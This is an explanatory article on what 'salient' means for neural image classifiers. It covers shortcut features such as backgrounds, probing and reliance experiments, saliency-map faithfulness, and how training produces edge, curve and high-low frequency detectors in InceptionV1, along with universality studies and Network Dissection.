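# What counts as salient in learned image classifiers, and how training data shapes their feature detectors

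## What "salient" can mean for an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, using a fixed list of classes. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable constants, called weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them on labelled photographs until most of the answers are right. As a result, the people who build a classifier usually cannot tell without further study which patterns in a picture its answer depends on.

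Much of that further study depends on what "salient" means. In psychology, something is salient if it stands out from its surroundings, as a lone red berry does in a green hedge. Computer vision researchers borrowed the word and extended it to what a network detects, what it uses, and what an explanation of the network highlights. A part of a picture can have one of these properties without the others.

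### From pixels to a class name

A computer represents a colour photograph as an array of numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three numbers per pixel (for red, green and blue), or 150,528 in all.

A convolutional neural network processes this array with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, and convolution means sliding that grid across the image: at each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. Take a 3-by-3 filter for a grey image, with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Over an evenly lit patch the products cancel and the sum is 0. Where the left-hand pixels have the value 10 and the right-hand pixels 200, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570, so this filter responds to vertical edges with the bright side on the right. Over the opposite edge the sum is −570. The network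 then applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. In symbols, with filter weights w, a constant b and input x:

a(i, j) = max(0, b + Σ w(u, v, c) · x(i + u, j + v, c))

The sum runs over the rows u, columns v and colour channels c of the filter, and a(i, j) is the activation at position (i, j). Applying one filter across the whole image gives a grid of activations called a channel, which is what "unit" means here. Because every position uses the same weights, a 5-by-5 filter on a grey image needs 25, whereas a neuron connected to every pixel of a 100-by-100 image would need 10,000.

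A layer contains many units, and each filter in the next layer slides over all their channels at once. Without the ReLU between them, two layers would amount to a single weighted sum. Each layer also widens the receptive field, the region of the original image that can affect a given activation. With 3-by-3 filters, this region is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 7 after three. It grows faster if the network has pooling layers, which keep only the largest or the average activation in each small neighbourhood. Units in late layers can therefore respond to something as large as a wheel or a face. A feature is any property of images that activations can track, such as a curve, fur or a grassy background. A feature detector is a unit, or a direction in the space of all activations, whose activation reliably rises when the feature is present.

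The last layer computes one more weighted sum for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If "cow", "dog" and "seal" have logits 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%.

Training requires a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.14 if the photograph shows a cow and 4.14 if it shows a seal. For each weight, gradient descent calculates how quickly the loss would change as that weight increased, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Training repeats this over the whole collection of photographs many times. The quantity that training minimises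 is called the training objective.

Cross-entropy depends only on the label and the predicted probabilities. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a weight that raises the cow logit in response to grass can lower the loss, as can a weight that responds to horns. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the label in training but fails once conditions change.

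Vision transformers, the other main family of classifiers, begin by cutting the image into square patches. The widely used ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others, and attention weights, which the network computes separately for each image, set how much comes from each one. Opposite corners of the image can therefore exchange information in the first layer, whereas in a convolutional network a cow's horn and hoof cannot affect the same activation until the receptive field has grown to cover both. Many vision transformers compute the logits from an extra token, the CLS token, which represents no patch of its own but gathers information from all of them. Others average the patch tokens instead. The softmax, the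 loss and gradient descent work as before.

### ImageNet

Most experiments on these questions use networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) puts the full collection at 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts. "ImageNet" usually refers to the subset used in a yearly competition, which has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers gathered the pictures from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each one contained its class. When they checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

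Each picture has a single label, which names an object without giving its location. In the average class the object fills 35.8% of the image area, so most of the image is something other than the labelled object. The class list is also weighted towards dogs, which make up roughly one ImageNet class in eight. For the 2012 competition the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. PASCAL VOC, the standard benchmark before ImageNet, had one class for all dogs. A network can only score well on ImageNet's dog classes if it detects the small differences between breeds.

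### A cow on a beach

Suppose an image classifier is trained on classes including "cow" and "seal", using photographs of cows standing in meadows and seals lying on beaches. When it is then given a photograph of a brown cow on pale sand, with the sea behind it, it labels the photograph "seal".

A person who glances at this photograph looks at the cow first, so the cow is salient in the psychologist's sense. This kind of salience is a fact about people and doesn't depend on the classifier.

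The network may still encode the cow's outline even though it gave the wrong answer. The outline is an encoded feature if the activations differ consistently between pictures with such an outline and pictures without one, because someone could then use the activations to tell whether the outline is present.

Feature reliance is the amount by which accuracy on ordinary photographs falls when a feature is removed. Suppose that painting out the grass in meadow pictures lowers this classifier's accuracy by five points, and painting out the cow lowers it by sixty. The classifier then relies far more on the cow than on the meadow in such pictures. Cue preference is which of two features decides the answer when they point to different classes. When the cow is on the beach, the background decides the answer. The two results are consistent because, with the grass painted out, nothing in the picture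 points to another class, so the cow is nearly enough by itself. On the beach, a great deal of sand points to "seal" and outweighs the cow. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make the general point that a cue can decide such a conflict because it is more conspicuous, even if it is not the more predictive one.

Finally, "salient" can mean highlighted in a saliency map, an image-sized array of scores meant to show how much each pixel or region mattered to the output. The procedure that computes the scores is called an attribution method. For the beach photograph, the map might highlight the sand, or it might highlight the cow, whose dark edges against a pale background are the strongest contrast in the picture. A viewer who trusted the second map would conclude that the classifier had mistaken the cow's shape for a seal's, when the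 sand had actually determined the output. The second map would lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes.

This classifier is invented, but the cow example comes from published work. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the tags a commercial service gave to three photographs of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, the top five tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". For the third photograph, they included "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs are weak evidence, and "cow" could have been the sixth tag where it was missing.

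In their much larger main experiment, they trained a classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. It misclassified 19% of images from camera sites used in training and 41% from new sites in the same region. The background was only part of the cause. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error still rose from 8% to 20%, perhaps because lighting also changes from site to site.

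### Which experiment answers which question

An eye tracker can show where people look. Each question about the network needs its own experiment, and researchers draw unsupported conclusions when they use the experiment for one question to answer another.

**Encoding.** The standard way to test whether a layer encodes a feature is with a linear probe, a small classifier trained on that layer's activations while the network itself is left unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method. If the probe can tell pictures with the feature from pictures without it, the layer encodes the feature. The network may still not use it, because activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because it may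 be in a form that no weighted sum of the activations can extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this point with examples from language models.

Within one network, information can affect the output more in layers where it is harder to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the final layers, probes could read the count accurately from the tokens of the object patches, but those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes found only traces of the count in these tokens, but replacing them with tokens from another image could change the answer.

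Something close to the cow's situation also occurs in ordinary classifiers. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects from ImageNet photographs onto unfamiliar backgrounds and applied the final classification step of ViT-B/16 to each patch separately. In some of the errors, many patches were classified as the right object while the network as a whole predicted something else. The right class was among the network's top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases. However, most of the damage from unfamiliar backgrounds came from pictures in which few patches were classified as the right object.

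Experimenters measure **reliance** by removing a feature and recording how much accuracy drops. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut the objects out of ImageNet pictures, sorted into nine broad classes, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Because pasting leaves artifacts, they compared two sets of pasted pictures, one with backgrounds from the object's own class and one with backgrounds from random classes. Five networks of the time, all trained on ImageNet, scored 6 to 14 percentage points lower on the random backgrounds. This gap doesn't measure reliance alone, because a random background removes helpful information and usually also points to a wrong class.

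Plain backgrounds avoid the problem. When Bersch and colleagues set objects on black, white or noise, accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs, so more recent models still use context, though they rely much more on the object. In the reverse test, with the object erased and the gap filled in, six representative models were correct 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

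Comparing reliance on two different features is harder, because an accuracy drop depends on the severity of the operation as well as on the network. Burgert and colleagues found that convolutional networks lost more accuracy when they disrupted shape than when they smoothed away texture, and concluded that the networks depend mainly on shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that the two operations may destroy different amounts of useful information. When they matched the estimated loss of information, using a different operation to distort shape, all five convolutional networks they tried lost more accuracy from the suppression of texture.

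**Preference.** Researchers measure preference by building pictures in which two cues disagree and recording which one the classifier's answer matches. Bersch and colleagues do this when they paste objects onto backgrounds from unrelated classes. Across 35 models, accuracy fell steadily as object and background grew less alike, by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairs to the most distant. The trend reversed for a minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than nature, and nobody has yet explained why.

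The best-known conflict pictures combine the shape of one class with the surface texture of another. The usual score is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that this ratio can hide how little a model uses either cue. A model that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% scores 0.8, the same as a model that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

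**Attribution.** A saliency map can only be checked against a cause that is known in advance. A map that outlines the cow in a picture looks sensible whether or not the cow affected the network's output. Experimenters therefore need a network in which they have controlled what the output depends on. Xiao and colleagues came close by training one network on ordinary pictures and another on pictures with shuffled backgrounds. The second network classified about 15% of pictures correctly from backgrounds alone, against 11% for guessing, so a faithful map should give the background less weight for that network than for the first. The published maps differ in that direction, but they cover only two photographs and were compared by eye.

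## How training turns filters into feature detectors

Before training, a filter's weights are small random numbers, and it doesn't respond to any particular pattern. In the first layer, each step of gradient descent adds or subtracts pieces of the training pictures, so a trained filter often looks like something found in a photograph.

### What one training step does to a filter

Let x(p) be the patch of pixels under the filter at position p, and z(p) the filter's weighted sum there before the ReLU, so that z(p) = b + w · x(p). (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.) If one weight rises by a tiny amount, z(p) rises by that amount times the pixel beneath the weight. The loss then changes in proportion to δ(p), the error signal, which is the rate at which the loss L changes as z(p) rises. Since the filter uses the same weights at every position, the effects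 add up:

gradient of L with respect to w = Σ δ(p) x(p), summed over all positions p

Gradient descent takes a step of size h in the opposite direction:

new w = w − h Σ δ(p) x(p)

The step adds a scaled copy of the patch to the filter if δ(p) is negative, meaning a stronger response would have lowered the loss, and subtracts one if a stronger response would have raised it. A filter that slides one pixel at a time over a 224-by-224 picture collects about 50,000 such patches.

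The error signals start at the logits. With cross-entropy, the signal for the correct class is its predicted probability minus 1, and the signal for every other class is its predicted probability. If the classifier that gave "cow" 87%, "dog" 12% and "seal" 2% was shown a photograph of a seal, the signals are 0.87, 0.12 and −0.98, so the step lowers the cow logit and raises the seal logit. Backpropagation carries these signals to earlier layers. For each unit, it multiplies each signal in the next layer by the weight that connects the unit to it, adds up the products, and sets the total to zero if the ReLU had set the unit's activation to zero.

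A filter with only three pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it starts at (0, 0, 0) and meets two patches. On (1, 5, 9), which gets brighter from left to right, a stronger response would help, so δ = −1. On (5, 5, 5), which is evenly grey, a stronger response would hurt, so δ = +1. The gradient is

−1 × (1, 5, 9) + 1 × (5, 5, 5) = (4, 0, −4)

and one step of size h gives the filter h(−4, 0, 4). Its response to the first patch is now h(−4 + 0 + 36) = 32h, and its response to the second is h(−20 + 0 + 20) = 0.

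After one step, the filter is an edge detector. The middle weight is still zero because the two patches have the same middle pixel, so the copies cancelled. The weights add up to zero because the patches are equally bright overall, so brightening all three pixels equally leaves the response unchanged. The reversed edge (9, 5, 1) gives −32h, which a ReLU would turn into 0.

The example leaves out the ReLU because most software treats its slope at exactly zero as zero, so a filter that started with all zeros would never change. Random starting weights avoid this. They also keep the units in a layer from being identical, since units with the same incoming and outgoing weights would always receive the same updates.

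Later layers follow the same rule, except that x(p) is a patch of the previous layer's activations, so a training step adds and subtracts arrangements of features that earlier units have detected.

### Why edge and colour filters are so common

Over millions of patches, contributions with haphazard error signals largely cancel out. A pattern accumulates only if it is common in the pictures and helps somewhat to tell the classes apart. In photographs, neighbouring pixels mostly have similar brightness because they usually lie on the same surface. Abrupt changes in brightness tend to occur at outlines and shadows, where they continue along a line.

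The classic evidence that such statistics lead to edge filters comes from outside image classification. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of patterns from which they could rebuild any small patch of a natural image, using only a few patterns at a time. This is sparse coding. In its now usual form, it approximates a patch x as a sum of patterns φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each multiplied by an amount a₁, a₂ and so on, and chooses patterns and amounts to minimise

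‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows as more patterns are used, and λ sets its weight. The formula contains no labels. As Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) recall in *Structuring Sparsity*, the procedure still recovered small, oriented patterns like those that excite cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process input from the eyes.

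Researchers describe these patterns as Gabor filters, which consist of a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade out away from the centre. One well-placed Gabor pattern can account for most of an image patch that an outline crosses, whereas describing the patch pixel by pixel would take dozens of values. Edges are therefore a compact way to describe photographs, whatever the task. The result makes it unsurprising that classifiers learn edge filters, but it doesn't prove that they do so for the same reason, because cross-entropy doesn't reward using few patterns.

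Colour filters have a similar explanation. A pixel's red, green and blue values mostly rise and fall together as the light changes, so the differences between them carry separate information, often about the material. The first layer of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, is split into two unconnected branches. According to *Branch Specialization*, training produced black-and-white Gabor filters in one branch and detectors of broad colour differences in the other.

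If the filters result from training on photographs, training on other kinds of pictures should produce different ones. In white noise, every pixel has an independent random value, so shuffling the nine weights of a 3-by-3 edge filter does not change the distribution of its responses. White noise therefore does not favour the edge filter over its shuffled version, and any advantage would have to come from the labels. Computer-drawn pictures of solid shapes have outlines, so they should still favour edge filters. Both predictions are deduced from the update rule, not found by experiment, and the second depends on what the drawing program leaves out, such as colour or blur.

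### The first five layers of InceptionV1

A team at OpenAI studied, unit by unit, what happens after the first layer of InceptionV1, a classifier that Google researchers published in 2014 and trained on ImageNet. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out the programme, proposing that features are the basic parts of a network and that the weights between them form circuits, small sub-networks whose computation a person can understand. Later that year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers.

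The first layer of InceptionV1 contains mostly Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, but they are untidy. The team suspected that this was because the error signal had reached the layer only weakly, as InceptionV1 predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train. Many of the Gabor filters come in pairs, with one the negative of the other.

The second layer uses those pairs. After the ReLU, a filter with response z gives max(0, z) and its negative gives max(0, −z), which add up to |z|. The vertical-edge filter described earlier gave 570 on one edge and −570 on the opposite one, so a second-layer unit that adds the pair gives 570 for both. It detects an edge regardless of which side is bright. The visual cortex has cells with the same property, which neuroscientists call complex cells.

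In the third layer, units combine edges from neighbouring positions. About a quarter of them respond to lines, and others to corners, tiny curves and simple textures. The fourth layer adds small circles, triangles and larger curves. It also has units that detect the absence of colour through a very simple circuit. Nearly all their large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so any colour switches them off.

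By the fifth layer, there are detectors for spirals and object boundaries, and crude ones for eyes and small heads. Some units detect fur that parts in a particular direction, based on how simpler fur textures from the fourth layer are arranged. The team connected these units to the many dog breeds among ImageNet's classes. Edge detectors, by contrast, would presumably help with almost any set of photographs.

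This tour covers 1,056 units, and the researchers defined the families themselves. They said some families were categories of convenience, and many units in the fifth layer didn't fit any family.

### Curve detectors

Olah and colleagues spent months studying ten units in the fifth layer that seemed to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. Curves matter to the argument because they fall between edge detectors, which researchers already accepted, and detectors for ears or cars, which many doubted. The team listed seven lines of evidence that the units detect curves, each with different weaknesses.

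The first is feature visualisation, in which a program alters an image step by step to make a unit respond as strongly as possible. The resulting images always showed curves, even when the program also had to make them differ from one another. Since the program adds only what raises the activation, curves must cause the response. But an image optimised for the strongest response may be nothing like the images the unit normally receives.

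One of the researchers, Nick Cammarata, sorted more than 800 crops of ImageNet photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to each. The strongest activations came from clear curves in the expected orientation. Weak activations were messier and far more common. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for only 55% of the unit's average output. The team attributed much of the rest to faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and a visualisation of what had activated the unit showed curves in many of those crops. That check is only partly independent, because it represents each crop using the fourth layer's units, some of which are also curve detectors.

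A photograph also contains many features at once, which makes it hard to tell which one activates a unit. For example, many of the crops that most strongly activated one curve unit showed clocks. The team therefore drew artificial curves and varied their radius, orientation, colour and brightness separately. Some of these drawings drove units to 24 standard deviations above their average activation. Colour and brightness made little difference, sharp corners activated the units less than smooth arcs did, and straight edges got a partial response. The test also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

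For the fourth test, the team rotated photographs that activated one unit and recorded the responses of all ten units. This produced tuning curves, which plot a unit's response against one property of the input, in this case orientation. Each curve was bell-shaped and centered on the unit's preferred orientation, and as one unit's response faded, the next one's rose. A texture detector that happened to respond to clocks would not behave this way. The units covered the circle unevenly, with two wide gaps on one side. Units that respond to two orientations partly fill these gaps, as do further curve detectors that Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, recovered from combinations of units.

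The remaining evidence comes from the weights. A fifth-layer curve unit takes its input from a 5-by-5 grid of positions in the fourth layer, which already contains smaller, less exact curve detectors. The weights from a fourth-layer detector with the same orientation are large and positive along a curve, and zero or slightly negative around it. The unit therefore adds up evidence for a short arc running in the right direction at each point of that curve. The weights from fourth-layer detectors with the opposite orientation are negative at the same points, so a curve that bends the wrong way suppresses the unit. Curve units with other orientations have the same arrangement of weights, rotated to match.

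These grids slightly simplify the real network. InceptionV1 computes this step with two convolutions, but the researchers multiplied their weights together and ignored the ReLU in between. They also found many small weights whose role they could not explain.

Curve detectors feed into units in the next layer that we would expect to use curves, such as detectors for circles, spirals and rounded solid objects.

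If this account of the circuit is right, someone should be able to build curve detectors without training. Olah described a short Python program that sets the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, the last of which contains curve detectors. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared the hand-built units with the trained ones on artificial curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, says the circuit has around 50,000 weights and that the hand-built units mostly restored the network's performance when the team inserted them. Its author works on language models, however, and warns of possible errors about image models.

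These tests are strong evidence that the network encodes curves as a feature and that the next layer uses them. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the tests can't rule out some rare other stimulus that also activates the detectors. The tests also don't measure how much the classifier's accuracy depends on curves. An experiment on a later unit came closer to measuring that kind of dependence. Olah reported that when the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

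More recently, Fel and colleagues questioned whether ten separate detectors are the right description. They looked for small groups of directions in activation space that are active together, and found one group that responds to curves of every orientation. As a drawn curve turns through a full circle, the group's activations trace a closed loop. Any such loop is a sum of waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn, and the first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The wave that repeats twice has the same value when the curve is turned by 180 degrees. That would explain why, as reported in 2020, some curve detectors in the third and fourth layers also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees.

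On this reading, orientation is a single continuous quantity, and each curve unit responds to one range of it. The method assumes that features occupy small groups of directions, so it was bound to describe curves in that form. But it allowed the group 16 dimensions, many more than a circle needs, and most of the variation fell into three simple waves without the method forcing it to. The tuning curves measured in 2020 are still correct, but on this reading they describe one feature instead of ten.

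### A feature nobody had predicted

Neuroscientists had found curve detectors in animals long before, so the team might have found them in InceptionV1 partly because they expected to. High-low frequency detectors are better evidence that the method can find something new. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in the fourth layer that respond when one side of their receptive field has fine, rapidly changing detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low spatial frequency).

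Camera focus helps explain the feature. When a photographer focuses on a hummingbird, the garden behind it is blurred, so fine detail often stops at the edge of the bird. The units also respond where there is no such edge, for instance to the lettering of a watermark, so they are not simply boundary detectors.

To test the units, the researchers drew patterns with fine stripes on one side and coarse stripes on the other, varying the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered all 360 degrees.

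Factoring the weights into a few non-negative components separated the circuit's third-layer inputs into two clusters of units, one for fine textures and one for coarse. Every detector in the family uses the same two clusters. Each detector has positive weights from the fine-texture cluster on one side and from the coarse-texture cluster on the other, and negative weights from each cluster on the opposite side. The clusters themselves respond to texture in almost any orientation, and a detector's orientation depends only on how its two sides are laid out.

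The detectors mainly feed into boundary detectors in the fifth layer. Of the 20 fifth-layer units most strongly connected to them, eight help detect boundaries of some kind. These mostly respond the same way whichever side of the boundary is sharp, much as the second layer responds to an edge regardless of which side is bright.

### Do the same features recur across networks?

Olah and colleagues also made a bolder claim, which they called universality, that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained for different tasks. If they are right, findings about InceptionV1 carry over to other classifiers. They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in three other convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and saw some of these low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. The 2021 article found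 high-low frequency detectors between 29% and 33% of the way through each network it compared, with the same two-part circuit in the networks whose weights it analysed.

They fairly called this evidence anecdotal, because they had picked out a few features and looked for them by eye. Matching features statistically can also mislead, because a detector for fur and a detector for whole dogs are quite different features but would respond to nearly the same photographs.

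*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) describes work in which researchers sorted millions of trained filters from convolutional networks where each filter slides over a single channel. They found a few shapes that recurred in every layer. These were close to a smooth bump (a Gaussian) or to the slopes of one, which act as soft edge detectors. The researchers later proposed that filters of this type tend towards the same small set of shapes whatever the dataset, architecture or depth. This evidence covers only the shapes of filters, and two networks with the same shapes could still combine them into different features.

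Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied activations at the other end of the network, just before the output. They gave 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 vision models and used these activations to calculate how similarly each model represented every pair of photographs. They then summarised each model's similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension is a list of scores, one per photograph, and its scores might be high for all pictures of food. To see whether a dimension recurs, they paired the dimensions of different models one-to-one, matched it with its best counterpart in every other model, and averaged the squared cosine between the two lists. After a correction for chance, an average of 1 would mean that every model has the same dimension, and 0 that the resemblance is accidental.

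Scores for how widely each dimension was shared across models ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model agree at about 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension reached only 64% of the possible score. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored close to zero, which means training produces the overlap. When people looked at the top pictures for each dimension, they found no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared.

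The most widely shared dimensions mostly grouped pictures by kind of object, while the readable dimensions peculiar to one model more often tracked colour or texture. This is compatible with the earlier finding that low-level features are the ones that recur, because the two studies measured different things. All first layers can have edge detectors even if networks differ in how much colour and texture shape their final comparison of objects. The dimensions peculiar to one model were no less important to that model's similarities than the shared ones, so a catalogue of universal features would leave out much of what any given network computes.

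Some researchers are more sceptical. Mahner and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, who argue that common similarity measures give inflated values for wide and deep networks, and that the similarity left after correction is mainly in which inputs are close neighbours. They also cite Kumar and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that networks can behave alike while their internal representations differ greatly. Olah himself noted in 2020 that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed to have few features that people could interpret.

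How much the overlap depends on training is less clear. Among 64 models trained to classify ImageNet, Mahner and colleagues found no significant difference between convolutional networks, transformers and two other designs, but some groups were small and a sizeable effect is still possible. The effect of training was clearer in a set of 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained for a different task. All had low scores, but the scores depended on the task. Networks trained to remove noise from pictures had the fewest shared dimensions, and those trained to name objects had the most.

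Changing the training images had mixed effects. Models trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes scored about the same as models trained on its much larger collection. But in a comparison of four networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. The case for universality is therefore strongest for early features in networks trained on varied photographs, which researchers have also studied most, and much weaker for features learned for a narrow task or from a narrow set of images.

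## Finding out what units and directions respond to

The OpenAI team spent months on ten curve units, but a classifier has thousands. For the rest, researchers use quicker methods that suggest what a unit, or a direction in activation space, responds to. Nearly all of this work is about what the network encodes rather than what it relies on to classify images.

### Photographs that activate a unit strongly

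The simplest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, record one unit's activation on each, and look at the photographs with the highest values. Researchers usually also mark where in each photograph the activation peaked.

People can often name what a unit responds to. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of this on an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. People wrote short phrases for the units after looking at the image patches that activated them most, and other people judged whether the phrases fitted. The judges accepted a phrase for 57 of the 96 units in the first layer and 194 of the 256 in the fifth. Across all five layers, about a third of the units had no accepted phrase.

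However, the thing named may not be what activates the unit, as with the clocks in one curve unit's top crops. *Learned Features*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a unit whose top photographs all show a dog and a tennis ball. The unit may respond to the dog, the ball or both. The top photographs are also only those that activate the unit most strongly, and weaker activations can be messier, as they were for the curve unit that Cammarata checked.

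### Pictures made to order

Feature visualisation avoids the tennis ball by starting without a photograph. With the network's weights fixed, a program adjusts the pixels to find the picture x* that gives the unit the highest total activation:

x* = the x that maximises Σ a(i, j), summed over all positions

It usually starts from random noise and climbs by gradient ascent:

new x = x + h × (gradient of the activation with respect to x)

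Backpropagation computes this gradient as it does in training, except that it continues back to the pixels and the step increases the objective instead of decreasing it.

Without further constraints, gradient ascent may produce a picture that looks like noise. Suppose a picture has 150,528 values, and changing any one of them by one brightness level out of 255 changes the activation by 0.01. Changing every value by one level, each in the direction that raises the activation, would then raise it by about 1,505, and nobody looking at the picture would notice the difference. Gradient ascent can therefore make a unit respond strongly without producing a recognisable picture. People exploit the same weakness to make adversarial examples, which are photographs altered slightly to push the network towards a wrong class.

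Regularisation adds constraints that discourage such speckle. One is to shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly before each step. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions then can't reliably increase the unit's response, but a wheel still can after moving a few pixels. Another constraint penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and a third uses a second network, trained to produce natural-looking images, to generate the picture. However, the realism of the result may then come from the constraint rather than the unit.

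For the imaginary dog-and-ball unit, a visualisation showing snouts and fur but no ball would suggest that the ball only happened to be in the photographs. The method can also minimise a unit's activation. In InceptionV1, the visualisation that maximises one unit in a middle layer shows wheels, and the one that minimises the same unit, measured before the ReLU, shows something with eyes. The unit's top photographs would not reveal the eyes.

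However, a visualisation finds only one high point of the unit's response. Suppose two units both respond most to dog snouts, but the second also responds moderately to car doors. Both visualisations would show snouts, yet in a collection with many cars and few dogs, most of the second unit's output would come from car doors. The pictures also come without a score, and many show patterns that have no name. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) adds that a visualisation doesn't reveal whether the rest of the network uses the unit to detect what the picture shows.

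### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues developed Network Dissection to give each unit a score and a name that didn't depend on someone's impression. The method compares where a unit is active with where people have marked a concept. For the markings, they merged several existing data sets into one called Broden, which has about 60,000 images with labels for more than 1,000 objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels outline the concept pixel by pixel.

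The method first needs a rule for when a unit counts as active. For each unit k, it finds the threshold T that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. It then enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and keeps the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask, M(x), for image x. If L(x) is the set of pixels that people labelled with concept c, the score is

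IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The vertical bars denote a pixel count, and the sums run over the images that have labels of the relevant kind. The score is the intersection over union, which is 1 if the mask and the label match exactly and 0 if they never overlap. The unit is named after its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 10,000 pixels and the label "dog" covers 20,000, with 5,000 pixels in both. The union is 10,000 + 20,000 − 5,000 = 25,000 pixels, so the score is 0.2. A real dog detector in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) scored 0.203. The cut-off is much lower. With a mask and label of the same sizes, an overlap of 1,154 pixels would pass, even though 88% of the mask would lie on something other than a dog. When Network Dissection names a unit after a concept, no other concept on the list fits better, but the fit may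 still be loose.

The fixed 0.5% also limits the scores of common concepts. A colour that fills an eighth of all pixels can score at most about 0.005 / 0.125 = 0.04, even for a unit that responds only to that colour.

To check the automatic names, Bau and colleagues showed people the top patches of AlexNet units that already had an accepted phrase. The raters judged that the automatic name fit 37% of these units in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% for phrases that people had written. Some mismatches are differences in word choice, such as when the method named a unit "crosswalk" and a person had written "horizontal lines".

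A unit is one of many directions in activation space, and earlier work had found random mixtures of units just as easy to interpret as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures came from a rotation, which loses no information, so the network would give the same answers if the next layer reversed it. Yet the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. An extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that when the later layers were retrained on the rotated activations, accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation.

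Training therefore aligns some features with single units, although the task doesn't require it. A likely reason is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so it affects single units differently from any mixture of them.

### Networks trained on scenes, on objects and without labels

The extended study used the method to count how many different concepts had at least one detector in each network's last convolutional layer. Networks trained on the scene collections Places205 and Places365 had detectors for more concepts than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet. The researchers attributed this to scenes being made up of objects, so that detecting the objects helps to recognise the scene. For instance, one unit in a scene network detected table lamps, though the scene labels don't include lamps.

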